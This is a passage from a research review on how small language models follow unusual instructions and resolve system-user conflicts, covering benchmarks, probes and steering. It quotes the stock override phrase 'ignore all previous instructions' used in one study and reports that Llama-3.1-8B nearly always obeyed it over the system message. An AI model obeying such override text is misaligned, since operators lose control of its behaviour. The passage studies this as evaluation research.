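Qwen2.5-1.5B's baseline of 0.36 is also close to guessing, but its drop is more informative. Guessing and then making the change correctly would still have scored about 0.34. The model averaged only about 0.03, so it hardly ever made the required change.

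The prompts told the models to reason first, so a lack of room to reason can't explain all these failures. It may explain some, since the models could write at most 1,024 tokens, and some wrote out their reasoning without reaching a final answer. Small models may also reason too poorly for reasoning to help.

Some of the changes are difficult even for a model with no habit to overcome. Language models process tokens instead of letters, but one item requires a phrase spelled backwards, "seceip elbitsegid otni woc lluf a etamiced lliw". Recent larger models have less trouble with this. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), a test of such character-level tasks, the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 did almost perfectly on four of them with reasoning on or off. Qwen3.6-27B did better with reasoning off when the prompt contained one worked example.

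Printing an option's text instead of its label is a better test of habit because it requires no spelling tricks. This change alone lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's score by 0.20 from a baseline of 0.36, and some models ignored the instruction and kept printing the label. The larger Qwen2.5-14B also lost 0.20, but from a baseline of 0.75.

### Instructions that should change nothing

Some instructions apply only under a condition. One prompt asks how to winterise windows and instructs the model to add one to the answer if it is a number. The correct option is a sentence about weather stripping, so the model should print it unchanged. Murthy and colleagues call these distractor instructions. On most of them, scores fell by 5% to 10% for Llama models and by 20% to 30% for Qwen and Phi models.

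These mistakes are the opposite of a stubborn habit, because the instruction changes an answer it should not have affected. In the toy case from the section on training, such mistakes can make a model score better by ignoring instructions.

The largest falls, of 55% to 75%, came on questions with numeric answers, when the instruction was to reverse the answer and alternate its capitals. The researchers count this instruction as a distractor, but a model can still reverse the digits of 1250 even though they have no capitals, so the falls are a poor measure of distraction.

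### Letters, numbers and Roman numerals

Lim and Lim (2026), in *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, tested instructions that require no change to the answer. They call a directive atomic if it is simple, self-contained and unambiguous. Their directive was to pick the correct option and respond with only its label. They ran the same multiple-choice questions with the options labelled A to D, 1 to 4 or I to IV, and changed the instruction to match. An answer counted only if it was exactly the right label.

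The researchers tested 20 instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The table shows some of these models' percentage accuracy on MMLU, a set of questions on 57 subjects. Random guessing would score 25%. The last column shows accuracy with letter labels when they removed the instruction but kept the question and options.

| Model | Numbers | Letters | Roman numerals | Letters, no instruction |
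|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 37.7 | 5.5 | 0.4 | 15.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 56.7 | 17.9 | 0.8 | 32.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 62.7 | 13.1 | 21.3 | 7.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.8 | 70.4 | 67.9 | 37.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 79.6 | 79.9 | 78.7 | 73.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7 | 44.7 | 39.5 | 43.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 57.7 | 55.9 | 53.7 | 46.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.4 | 29.1 | 2.9 | 19.5 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 38.3 | 37.9 | 31.8 | 38.4 |

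Size alone doesn't predict whether a model will use the required label. Qwen models improved sharply between 3 and 7 billion parameters, but Llama models showed no such pattern. The 1- and 3-billion-parameter Llama models did about equally well with letters and numbers, while the 8-billion-parameter model did badly with letters and almost always failed with Roman numerals. Llama-3.1-70B scored 80.6% with numbers and 8.4% with Roman numerals.

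In many of the failures, models answered with numbers instead of letters. On MMLU-Pro, a harder set with up to ten options, Qwen2.5-3B was told to use letters but gave a permitted letter only 7% of the time and a number about 90% of the time. This is surprising, since exams commonly label their options with letters. Lim and Lim suggest that the errors come partly from preferences that models acquire in training and from how they divide text into tokens.

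The test conditions probably contributed. Lim and Lim compressed the models to four bits per parameter, which can make them less accurate, and their exact-match rule rejects an answer such as "The answer is A". Murthy and colleagues let models reason first and used software to find the final answer. In their test, Llama-3.1-70B gave the correct label, normally a letter, 79% of the time. It scored only 47% with letters on MMLU. The questions also differed, but the model can answer with letters under some conditions.

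The reverse happened with Llama-3.2-1B. It gave a permitted letter on 89% of MMLU-Pro questions in the label test, so its baseline of 0.10 in the earlier test may have been due more to the prompt to reason step by step than to an inability to print a label.

Standard benchmarks usually lack a control without the instruction. Removing it made almost no difference for Llama-3.2-1B and OLMo 2 1B when the options were labelled with letters. The labels were apparently enough to produce an answer in the right form, so these models' high compliance is not evidence that they used the instruction. For Qwen2.5-7B, removing the instruction lowered accuracy from 70% to 38% with letters and from 68% to 26% with Roman numerals, so that model clearly used it. The two smallest Qwen models did better without the instruction, so it affected them but didn't produce the behaviour it required.

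In another experiment, Lim and Lim deleted the text of the options and left only the labels. Models picked the correct label at about the chance rate with numbers, but about half as often with letters or Roman numerals. This is weaker evidence of a failure to follow instructions, because it would be sensible to reply that the options are missing, and the exact-match rule would count that reply as wrong.

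Adding three worked examples to the prompt gave no statistically significant improvement overall. Even when the answers in the examples were letters, Qwen2.5-3B gave a permitted letter only 10% of the time on MMLU-Pro.

Lim and Lim also compared five tuned models with their base models, which the Qwen3.5 experiment did not do. The smallest Qwen models already favored numbers before tuning. On MMLU-Pro, the 1.5-billion-parameter base model scored about 21% with numbers and 5% with letters, and the tuned version scored 25% and 5%. Tuning helped the 14-billion-parameter model much more, raising its accuracy with Roman numerals from about 14% to 45%. The gap between labels narrowed in only five of the ten comparisons across all five pairs and both prompt types. These results suggest that tuning can leave a small model's formatting habit almost unchanged, though they cover only two Qwen models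 below 7 billion parameters.

### Instructions that go against annotation habits

*Inverse IFEval*, from ByteDance and several Chinese universities, targets habits that its developers believed tuning creates. They listed the conventions of SFT data, such as correct spelling, tidy formatting and commented code, and devised eight types of instruction that go against them. Experts used language models to help produce 1,012 items, half in English and half in Chinese. A language model judge scored the responses, and after adjustments its scores agreed with human experts' 98% of the time.

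The table shows English scores for two Qwen3 models, each in an Instruct version that answers directly and a Thinking version that reasons first.

| Type of item | 30B Instruct | 30B Thinking | 235B Instruct | 235B Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Include a set number of typos | 13.95 | 47.29 | 35.66 | 56.59 |
| Get a set number of easy questions wrong | 14.34 | 57.35 | 21.86 | 58.42 |
| Obey only the last of several changing requests | 39.51 | 60.49 | 59.26 | 64.81 |
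| Answer from a text that contains a false claim | 45.68 | 72.22 | 51.85 | 68.52 |
| Notice that a familiar-looking problem is trivial | 38.10 | 47.62 | 46.75 | 40.26 |
| Point out that no option is correct | 27.04 | 11.11 | 34.81 | 5.93 |
| All eight types | 30.43 | 49.21 | 40.28 | 54.22 |

One of the other two types requires code without comments, and the other requires advice without lists or paragraph breaks. The table leaves out the figures for these two types because the overall scores match the published item counts only if the developers swapped those figures somewhere.

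Reasoning raised the overall English scores by about 19 points for the smaller model and 14 for the larger. The gains were greater in Chinese, where the smaller model went from 31.42 to 61.56 and the larger from 43.28 to 70.62. The developers also ran one ByteDance model, Doubao-Seed-1.6, with reasoning on and off. It did better with reasoning on, so the separate training of the Qwen3 versions is unlikely to explain all of their gains.

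Reasoning had the opposite effect when no option was correct. In one item, two workshops assemble 36 and 40 televisions a day, and the model must choose how many they make in 20 days. The answer is 1,520, but the options run from 1,516 to 1,519. The prompt doesn't tell the model to report errors, so choosing the nearest option is unhelpful but doesn't break an instruction.

The familiar-looking problems are also a doubtful test of instruction following. One example is a question about how far two people run along a 400-metre path, which includes their speeds as a distraction. Without these two types, reasoning would raise the smaller model's score by about 25 points and the larger model's by 23.

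The smallest tested model with a published size is Qwen3-30B-A3B, so the benchmark shows that habits persist in large models but not how small ones behave. It also tests no base models, so it can't confirm that the habits came from SFT.

A model that scores well on ordinary constraints may still score badly on unusual ones. Among the 15 models that the developers ranked on both tests, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct came fifth on IFEval and last on Inverse IFEval.

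When the developers also sampled 32 responses per item from five models and kept the best, four of the models scored close to or above 90. If the models do sometimes produce the required response, reinforcement learning could make it more common. However, sampling many responses also gives the judge more chances to pass a bad one by mistake. If the judge wrongly passed 2% of bad responses, a set of 32 bad responses would contain at least one false pass about 48% of the time.

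### Maths problems with constraints

*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained to reason better about mathematics don't necessarily follow instructions better. Its benchmark, MathIF, attaches one to three constraints to each of 420 maths problems, from primary-school exercises to competition questions. A program can check the constraints, which include avoiding commas, answering in Chinese and ending with a given phrase.

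The study tested 23 reasoning models. The table shows the share of prompts on which a model met every constraint, and the share of problems it solved with and without constraints. The DeepSeek distilled models are smaller models that learned to reason through SFT on the outputs of the larger DeepSeek-R1.

| Model | All constraints met | Solved, no constraints | Solved, with constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
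| Qwen3-0.6B | 27.9% | 41.0% | 32.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 30.2% | 62.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 44.1% | 68.1% | 58.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.9% | 69.5% | 66.4% |
| DeepSeek distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 17.1% | 52.9% | 31.7% |
| DeepSeek distilled Qwen, 7B | 26.4% | 65.2% | 48.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 9.1% | 46.9% | 37.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 43.8% | 72.6% | 70.0% |

The 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model solved more of the unconstrained problems than Qwen3-0.6B but met the constraints much less often. Within the Qwen3 family, however, the larger models were generally better at both. A model can therefore be good at maths and poor at following instructions, but these comparisons don't show that improving one ability weakens the other.

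Fu and colleagues also looked at four models' responses and found few that both solved the problem and met the constraints. They took this as a sign that models often sacrifice one for the other. But few responses would do both even if the two were unrelated, because each is fairly uncommon. Qwen3-0.6B, for example, met all the constraints on 28% of prompts and solved 32% of the problems. With no link between them, it would do both on only 9% of prompts, solve the problem but break a constraint on 23%, and meet the constraints but fail to solve the problem on 19%.

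Their training experiment is better evidence that training on maths can make a model worse at following instructions. They trained Qwen2.5 base models on maths problems, using worked solutions from a larger model, rewards for correct answers, or both. SFT on the worked solutions raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average maths score from 13.6 to 23.1, but the share of prompts on which it met every constraint fell from 16.0% to 7.9%. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share fell from 10.0% to 7.9%, a difference of only nine prompts. With rewards alone, the share hardly changed.

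This training didn't reward the models for meeting constraints, so the loss is not surprising. A developer could reward both correct reasoning and meeting constraints, so the loss doesn't show that better reasoning must make a model worse at following instructions.

Longer reasoning may also make a model worse at following instructions. Whenever the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model was about to stop reasoning, the researchers added the word "Wait" to make it continue. The more often they did this, the fewer constraints the model met on the easiest problems. Because the problems stayed the same, their difficulty can't explain the decline.

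Repeating the constraint at the end of the reasoning raised the share of prompts on which the distilled model met every constraint from 17% to 22%. For Qwen3-32B, the share rose from 44% to 59%. The researchers think that a long stretch of reasoning separates the instruction from the answer and weakens the instruction's influence. However, the repetition also made the distilled model solve fewer problems, 22% instead of 32%.

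### Why reasoning helps in one test and hurts in another

These findings are compatible because the studies make different comparisons. MathIF compares reasoning models with different amounts and kinds of reasoning training, so it doesn't show that they would follow instructions better without any reasoning. *Inverse IFEval* compares reasoning with direct answers, and its Thinking models had much broader training than the maths training in Fu and colleagues' experiment.

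The instructions also require different things. A model told to get exactly five of ten easy questions wrong has to choose which ones to miss and keep count, which it can do in its reasoning. Avoiding commas only requires it to control each token of the final answer. Senthil Kumar found the same division on IFEval. For example, reasoning raised the 1.8-billion-parameter Hunyuan model's score on planning constraints by 20.1 points and lowered its score on exact details by 9.6. Many of MathIF's constraints depend on exact details.

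The subject of the model's reasoning probably matters too. In MathIF, the model presumably spends most of its reasoning on the maths, whereas in a request for deliberate mistakes the instruction is the main problem. Senthil Kumar used another language model to score how relevant each part of the Qwen3 models' reasoning was to the constraint. The most relevant part came in the first third of the reasoning about half the time. This fits Fu and colleagues' result from repeating the constraint just before the answer, but the scoring model was built for web search, so its scores are only a rough guide.

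Thinking about an instruction doesn't ensure that the model follows it in its final answer. For planning constraints, the reasoning was on average most relevant to the constraint when the model failed with reasoning on but succeeded with it off.

The most direct evidence on how reasoning affects small models comes from IFEval, whose constraints seldom go against a strong habit. The sources disagree on whether reasoning raises or lowers scores. Senthil Kumar's scores for Qwen3 fell at every size with reasoning on, but the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, written by the models' developers, gives higher scores. They rose from 67.1 to 72.5 at 1.7 billion parameters, from 81.2 to 81.9 at 4 billion, and from 83.0 to 85.0 at 8 billion.

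A different way of counting probably doesn't explain the disagreement, because Senthil Kumar's scores fell both for whole prompts and for individual instructions. Senthil Kumar always took the most probable token, which could explain some of the disagreement if the Qwen team drew tokens at random. For models of these sizes, reasoning seems to have so little effect on how well they follow ordinary constraints that the details of the test can reverse it.

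## When system and user instructions conflict

In Hugging Face's example, a system message tells a chatbot to talk like a pirate. If the user then asks for plain modern English, the model follows an instruction whichever style it uses, so it needs a rule for choosing between the two. This differs from a request for the opposite sentiment label, where a single instruction conflicts with the model's habit.

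Under the usual rule, called the instruction hierarchy, system instructions prevail over user instructions when the two conflict. OpenAI adopted this rule in its 2024 Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. Developers have good reason to want it even for harmless matters such as format. If a program expects JSON, a structured data format, and the user gets the model to write prose, the program breaks. But the hierarchy is a convention, so a model that always obeys the user may be very good at following instructions and not have learned that system instructions take priority.

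A model may still prefer one of the two formats out of habit. To cancel this out, researchers can run each conflict in both directions, first with English requested in the system message and Spanish in the user message, and then the reverse. A model that always wrote English would follow the system message exactly half the time. A score well below 50% therefore means the model tends to follow the user message, or whichever message comes last.

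### Forty-one conflicts in both directions

Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, wrote 41 pairs of incompatible instructions. The pairs include using a bulleted or a numbered list, writing in the past or present tense, and beginning with "Hello" or "Greetings". A program checks which instruction the response follows. The researchers put one instruction in the system message and the other in the user message, then swapped them. They combined each arrangement with 50 tasks and 25 combinations of wording. Some system messages said that the instruction took absolute priority, and some users pleaded that their request was really important. Each of eight models received the resulting 102,500 prompts.

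When only one of the instructions was present, every model followed it at least 94% of the time on average. When the two conflicted, the share of responses that followed the system instruction ranged from 10% to 96%. Since the models could carry out either instruction alone, this range reflects which one they prioritized. Llama-3.1-8B scored lowest, far enough below 50% to show that it consistently favored the user's message. One of the five user wordings told the model to ignore all previous instructions, and with that wording Llama followed the system message at most 2% of the time. Leaving those prompts out would raise its average only to about 12%.

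A model might follow the system instruction just because it comes first. To allow for this, Balp-Straffon and colleagues also put both instructions in a single user message, and defined the System Authority Delta (SAD) as

SAD = S − D

where S is the share of responses that follow the system instruction in a conflict with plain wording, and D is the share that follow the same instruction when it comes first in a user message containing both. If a model follows an instruction 80% of the time from the system message and 60% of the time from the start of the user message, its SAD is +0.20.

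| Model | SAD | Responses that mention the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E2B | −0.03 | 1.0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | +0.19 | 15.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.45 | 4.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | +0.02 | 34.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | +0.20 | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.15 | 0.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.29 | 5.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.26 | 6.3% |

E2B and E4B have about 2 and 4 billion parameters, not counting large lookup tables. Within Gemma 4, the system message has more influence in larger models. Gemma 3 has no separate system role. Its chat template adds the system text to the user's message, so the model receives nearly the same text under both conditions. As expected, its SAD is close to zero.

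### Separate messages change the winner

For the other models, the two halves of the SAD differ in more than the role, because the instructions are in separate messages in the conflict condition but share one message in the comparison. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, tested how much this matters on 14 models with 0.6 to 122 billion parameters. Their scenarios are ordinary software tasks in which the instructions conflict on details such as how to capitalise field names in data the model writes, where to save a file, or which tool to call first.

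In one experiment, a line from the user conflicted with a line from a note saved in an earlier session, and neither was in the system message. The researchers put the two lines in the same message or in separate ones. The table shows how often the models followed the first line, as a share of replies that followed either. The last column comes from a different experiment, in which the first line was in the system message and the conflicting line came later, from the user, a tool or a saved note. All these models had reasoning turned on.

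| Model | First line wins, same message | First line wins, separate messages | System line wins against a later one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 80.4% | 45.7% | 11.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 86.2% | 36.0% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.2% | 27.9% | 11.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 72.4% | 30.0% | 17.4% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 92.8% | 56.6% | 28.2% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 94.7% | 57.6% | 31.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 86.5% | 30.7% | 15.7% |
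| Qwen3.5-9B | 85.8% | 25.2% | 11.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 82.6% | 40.8% | 34.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 76.3% | 53.4% | 62.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 75.1% | 53.2% | 75.7% |

Splitting the lines into two messages lowered the first line's share for every model, by 45 percentage points for Qwen3-8B. So a model that gave no weight to the system role could still have a strongly negative SAD. Laddha and colleagues did not test Llama or Qwen2.5, so the size of the effect on those models' scores is unknown, but it could account for all of them. The positive values for Gemma 4 and gpt-oss are harder to attribute to the split, because it would be expected to lower them.

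A better control puts the same text first in both cases, either as a system message or as a user message labelled as the operator's policy. When the conflict was about format, none of the 26 combinations of model and reasoning mode was less likely to follow the text as a system message. When the task was to call a tool or save a file, all 26 were less likely to follow it, by 6 to 49 points. But in those tasks the system message also contains the tool descriptions, so the role itself may not be the cause. Balp-Straffon and colleagues used only format and style constraints, and this control provides no evidence that the system role makes models less likely to follow those.

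Models don't always favour the first of two conflicting instructions in a message. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues) added contradictory requirements to long user requests. Llama-3.1-8B met the original requirement 67% of the time when the contradiction came before it and 43% when it came after. These requests averaged 139 words and six kinds of requirement, whereas most instructions in the software scenarios were a single line, so prompt length may determine whether a model follows the earlier or later instruction.

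### Other tests of the hierarchy

*Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2026) used six conflicts over language, capitalisation, length and wording, again in both directions. The table gives percentages, and its second column averages over short and long prompts and over three ways of dividing the instructions between the messages.

| Model | Follows a single instruction | Follows the system in a conflict | Mentions the conflict |
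|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 86.4 | 9.6 | 0.1 |
| Llama-8B | 80.3 | 10.1 | 15.9 |
| Llama-70B | 89.9 | 16.4 | 20.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2 | 29.9 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.4 | 45.8 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4o | 90.8 | 40.8 | 12.0 |

The two small models followed the system message least, but GPT-4o mini did better than GPT-4o. In short prompts, adding "You must always follow this constraint" to the system message raised Llama-70B's score from 14.2 to 31.7, but Llama-8B's only from 6.8 to 10.8 and Qwen-7B's from 10.1 to 11.8.

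The models also had default preferences. When both constraints were in the user message and neither was given priority, all six models favoured lower case over capitals, and they favoured longer texts over shorter ones when the length limit was in sentences. When the limit was in words, Qwen-7B strongly preferred fewer than 50 and Llama-8B more than 300.

Geng and colleagues also put both constraints in one user message and attributed them to people of different standing, such as a CEO and an intern. Among responses that met exactly one constraint, Qwen-7B chose the CEO's 54.0% of the time, and it chose one backed by 90% of experts over a minority suggestion 65.8% of the time. When the constraints were in separate system and user messages, it had chosen the system's only 14.4% of the time. The researchers concluded that social standing influences models more than the system and user roles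 do. For Qwen-7B, this is true of how often the model followed the higher authority, but not of how far the results moved from 50%, the score expected in this balanced design from a model that ignored standing. The CEO's authority added only about 4 points, while separating the messages shifted the result by about 36 points towards the user. That shift, which may come from the roles or from the order of the messages, is in the opposite direction to the one developers want.

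For *IHEval*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) moved the format rules of IFEval prompts into the system message and wrote user messages that agreed or disagreed with them. Llama-3.1-70B scored 88.3 with everything in one user message, 82.9 when the system and user messages agreed, and 14.3 when they conflicted. GPT-4o mini scored 84.5, 82.3 and 33.9. So the models could use format rules from a system message, and only the conflict caused the large drop. The benchmark doesn't appear to repeat each conflict with the two instructions swapped, so a preference for certain formats may affect these scores. Zhang, Li and colleagues tested 13 models, including several with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and concluded that the handling of conflicts "does not scale effectively with model size".

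Scores are much higher in *IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), where 32 model configurations averaged 84.5% on conflicts about format. Many of its system messages forbid something, such as using a certain word, and the user then asks for it. A model can pass this kind of test by refusing, whereas a model told to write in Spanish has to produce Spanish. The models tested are also newer.

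McCauley and colleagues included no open model with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The nearest is Gemma 4 26B-A4B, which uses about 4 billion of its 26 billion parameters for each token. It scored 87.3% on format without reasoning and 96.7% with it, while the larger Qwen3 235B-A22B scored 62.0%. Across several kinds of conflict, the Qwen model's score rose from 33.1% to 70.6% when the system message also included an instruction to ignore attempts to override the rule.

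### Noticing a conflict and mentioning it

A model could also point out the conflict and ask what to do, which would be especially useful when both instructions come from the same person. He and colleagues tested whether models notice contradictions within one user message. One request asks for an email of exactly five sentences and later for at least ten. The researchers first asked each model directly whether the request contained a conflict, and measured its answers by

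F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where R is the share of conflicts that the model found and P is the share of its "yes" answers that were right.

| Model | F1, in percent |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 32.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 43.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.9 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 41.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 74.1 |

None of the small models in the table clearly beats a program that always answers "yes". Such a program would find every conflict and score about 65.6, because about half of the requests contain one. Llama-3.1-8B looks fairly capable only when compared with random guessing, which would score 49.4. Qwen2.5-7B did get better at finding conflicts as the researchers added more of them to a request, so it had some ability to detect them. The models below 7 billion parameters missed many conflicts even in the requests that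 contained more of them.

Larger models often notice a conflict but don't mention it in their reply. When asked about conflicts, Qwen2.5-32B recognised nearly every request that had more than two. When only given such requests to carry out, it did not mention the conflicts at least 99.5% of the time. He et al. did not run this second test on small models. They also tried a prompt that told models to check for conflicts first. With that prompt, GPT-4o asked for clarification on 96% of the requests with one conflict, but also on 40% of those with none.

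Small models seldom mention conflicts between messages either. In the software scenarios, Laddha and colleagues found keywords that signal a conflict or a hedge in at most 2.9% of the replies that chose between two instructions. A model that mentions a conflict may still not resolve it as the developer wants. When Llama-8B mentioned one in the *Control Illusion* test, it followed the user half the time and the system message only a fifth of the time. Gemma-4-31B gave the system message the most weight of the eight models in the 41-pair test, but it mentioned the conflict in only 4% of its responses.

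### Separating size, family and chat template

A larger model doesn't necessarily give the system message more weight. The best way to isolate size is to compare models within one family, because they usually share a chat template. In Gemma 4, the weight of the system message increases steadily with size, but there are only three models, and Google may have trained the smaller ones differently. The two Llama models have nearly the same SAD although one is almost nine times as large, but they are different releases, 3.1 and 3.3. Among the Qwen3.5 models in the table above, those with 4 and 9 billion parameters followed the system line least often, and smaller and larger models followed it more often.

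Size matters more when the prompt states which instruction has priority. In another experiment, Laddha and colleagues gave each instruction a number and told the model that the lower number wins. With reasoning on, Qwen3.5 models chose the right instruction in the following share of the replies that followed one:

| Qwen3.5 size | 0.8B | 2B | 4B | 9B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the stated priority | 53.5% | 69.7% | 87.5% | 91.2% | 98.5% |

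When two instructions conflicted and numbers ranked them, the smallest model did little better than the 50% it would get by ignoring the numbers. The 9-billion-parameter model applied that ranking 91% of the time, but it followed an early system message over a later message only 12% of the time. It can rank instructions when told how, so it probably does poorly with the system message because it doesn't treat that message as having priority. The smallest model may be unable to apply a ranking at all. These percentages leave out replies that followed neither instruction, which makes the models look more reliable than they would be in use.

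Model family seems to matter more than size. With reasoning on, gpt-oss-120b followed its system prompt (which its template calls a developer message) in 75.7% of conflicts, and Qwen3.5-122B did so in 36.8%. But families differ in training data, chat template and much else. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to rank system instructions above developer instructions and both above the user's, and also gave it its own chat format. Laddha and colleagues note that their comparison can't separate the effects of training and format, and that they ran the families at different numerical precisions. Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 also differ in both template and training.

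A chat template that merges the system text into the user's message, as Gemma 3's does, gives the model no marker to tell the two apart. A separate system role makes the distinction possible, but Llama and Qwen have one and still mostly follow the user's instructions when the two conflict. Giving a finished model another family's template would not show whether the template or the training data explains this, since a chat model does much worse with markers it didn't learn. Researchers could instead train copies of one base model with the same template, and give only some of them training examples in which instructions conflict and the same role always takes priority.

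### Reading the outcome inside Llama-3.1-8B

Balp-Straffon and colleagues also examined what happens inside a model that rarely follows the system message. At each layer of the network, Llama-3.1-8B represents every token as a long list of numbers, h. The researchers recorded h at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and trained a linear probe to predict which instruction the response would follow. A linear probe is a weighted sum with a threshold:

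predict "system" if w · h + b > 0, and "user" otherwise

With equal numbers of responses of each kind, guessing would be right half the time. The best probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.97. The same method reached 0.95 on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.93 on gpt-oss-20b, but those peaks came from tokens the models wrote, the last one for Qwen and the first for gpt-oss.

Some outcomes are easy to predict without looking inside the model, because certain pairs nearly always go one way. A classifier given only the pair of constraints, the wordings and the direction of the conflict scored 0.80 for Llama. The researchers attribute the 17-point gap between this score and 0.97 to information that the prompt's surface features don't supply. The gap probably overstates that information, because the classifier has a single term for direction, shared by all 41 pairs. It therefore can't represent a model that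 favours English in one pair and numbered lists in another. A classifier with a separate direction term for each pair might come closer to 0.97.

The probe's accuracy is also to be expected, because if a response is about to begin with "Greetings", the numbers that produce that word must already favour it. The result shows that Llama's choice is largely settled before the first word, but not that the model represents the system message as having priority. On the other two models, the researchers trained probes on one category of constraint and tested them on another. Balanced accuracy averaged 0.50 on Qwen2.5-7B, the same as guessing, and 0.56 on gpt-oss-20b, compared with 0.68 and 0.65 within the same category. If the probes had found a general signal that the model would follow the system instruction, they should have done better on the new category.

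### Steering the choice

To test whether such a signal affects the outcome, the researchers changed it while Llama was writing. They used four of the conflicts: JSON or plain English, bulleted or numbered lists, past or present tense, and "Hello" or "Greetings". They trained a probe on each, averaged the four sets of weights into one direction v, and added a multiple of it to the model's numbers at layer 12:

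h_new = h + αv

A larger α steers the model more strongly towards whatever the probes associate with following the system message. Steering too strongly makes the model repeat itself, so the researchers counted only coherent responses. The share of these that followed the system instruction rose from 13.2% without steering to 53.0% with α = 7.

Compliance depended on which direction was used. At α = 5, it reached 0.395 with the averaged direction but only 0.11 to 0.26 with the four separate probes. The direction that best separated the two outcomes raised compliance to just 0.156. A direction can therefore predict the model's choice very well but have little effect on it.

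The average of 0.530 combines very different results for the two directions of some conflicts. When the system message asked for plain English and the user asked for JSON, steering raised compliance with the system message to 0.85. When the instructions were swapped, compliance stayed near zero. The model usually wrote plain English in the first case and seldom obeyed the request for JSON in the second, so steering may have favoured plain English regardless of who asked for it. The tense conflict shows the same pattern, with compliance at 0.95 when the system message asked for the present tense and almost zero when it asked for the past.

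Some of the successes on tense are doubtful for another reason. The program counts past-tense verbs and treats a response with none as present tense. In one steered response, the model switched to the future tense and wrote that the user would not be able to find any practical way to save money. The program counted this as following the system message.

The lists and greetings provide better evidence, because compliance rose above 0.65 in both directions. The same push favoured bullets when the system message asked for bullets and numbers when it asked for numbers, which a preference for one format can't explain. However, the researchers built the direction from the same four conflicts they tested it on, and did not try it on the other 37 or on another model.

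## Is the ability missing or unused? Evidence from inside models and from retraining

When a small model gives the usual answer to an unusual request, the output doesn't show whether the model couldn't work out the requested answer or could but didn't give it. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) warns that a failure in one setting isn't reliable evidence that a model lacks a skill, because another prompt often brings the skill out. Adding four worked examples to the prompt did this for GPT-4 in the tests with swapped labels. The paper also warns that one success isn't strong evidence of a general ability, because the model may have memorised something similar.

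Researchers have tried to tell a missing ability from an unused one by examining the numbers models compute while processing a prompt, and by briefly retraining models to see whether the behaviour appears.

### What a linear probe can detect

The classifier that predicted which instruction Llama-3.1-8B would follow was a linear probe, which takes a sum of the numbers in the model's internal state h, weighted by w, and adds a constant b. Researchers fit w and b on some labelled examples and test the probe on others, without changing the language model's parameters.

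Researchers keep the probe simple because a more powerful classifier might learn to compute the property on its own. Even a linear probe has one weight for each number in h (4,096 for Llama-3.1-8B), so it can pick up accidental patterns. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) checks for this by compressing h into fewer numbers, which leaves the probe with fewer weights. If the probe's accuracy hardly changes, the information was probably in the model's state and not a product of the probe.

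A probe could in principle settle whether a small model works out the opposite sentiment. Let s be +1 for a favourable review and −1 for an unfavourable one. Let t be +1 if the prompt asks for the true sentiment and −1 if it asks for the opposite. The requested label is "positive" when s and t have the same sign. A linear probe that had only s and t to work with would need weights that satisfy

w₁ + w₂ + b > 0 and −w₁ − w₂ + b > 0 (requested label "positive")

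w₁ − w₂ + b < 0 and −w₁ + w₂ + b < 0 (requested label "negative")

Adding the first two inequalities gives b > 0, and adding the other two gives b < 0, so no such probe exists. If a linear probe could read the requested label from a small model's state, then, the model must already have combined the sentiment with the instruction. If the model still output the usual label, it had computed the right answer but not used it. A state with thousands of numbers can contain such a combination by chance, so the compression check would matter here. None of the studies below ran this exact test, but one ran a similar test.

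### Nine tasks in three models

In *How LLMs Follow Instructions*, Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026) probed three instruction-tuned models with 0.5, 2 and 8 billion parameters. Each example pairs an instruction, such as to write a positive review, with a response that either complies or doesn't. For most tasks, the responses that don't comply are good responses to a different version of the instruction, such as a negative review, or a 20-word sentence where the prompt asked for five words. A probe therefore has to detect whether the response matches the instruction, because it can't rely on bad writing to identify the responses that don't comply. For positive and negative reviews, this is the same problem as s and t.

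The researchers trained a separate probe for each of nine tasks and a general probe on all nine together. The table shows some of the average accuracies. Guessing would score 0.50.

| Probe | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of characters | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Valid JSON | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Number of words | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Formal or informal style | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
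| Sentiment | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Topic | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| All nine tasks together | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

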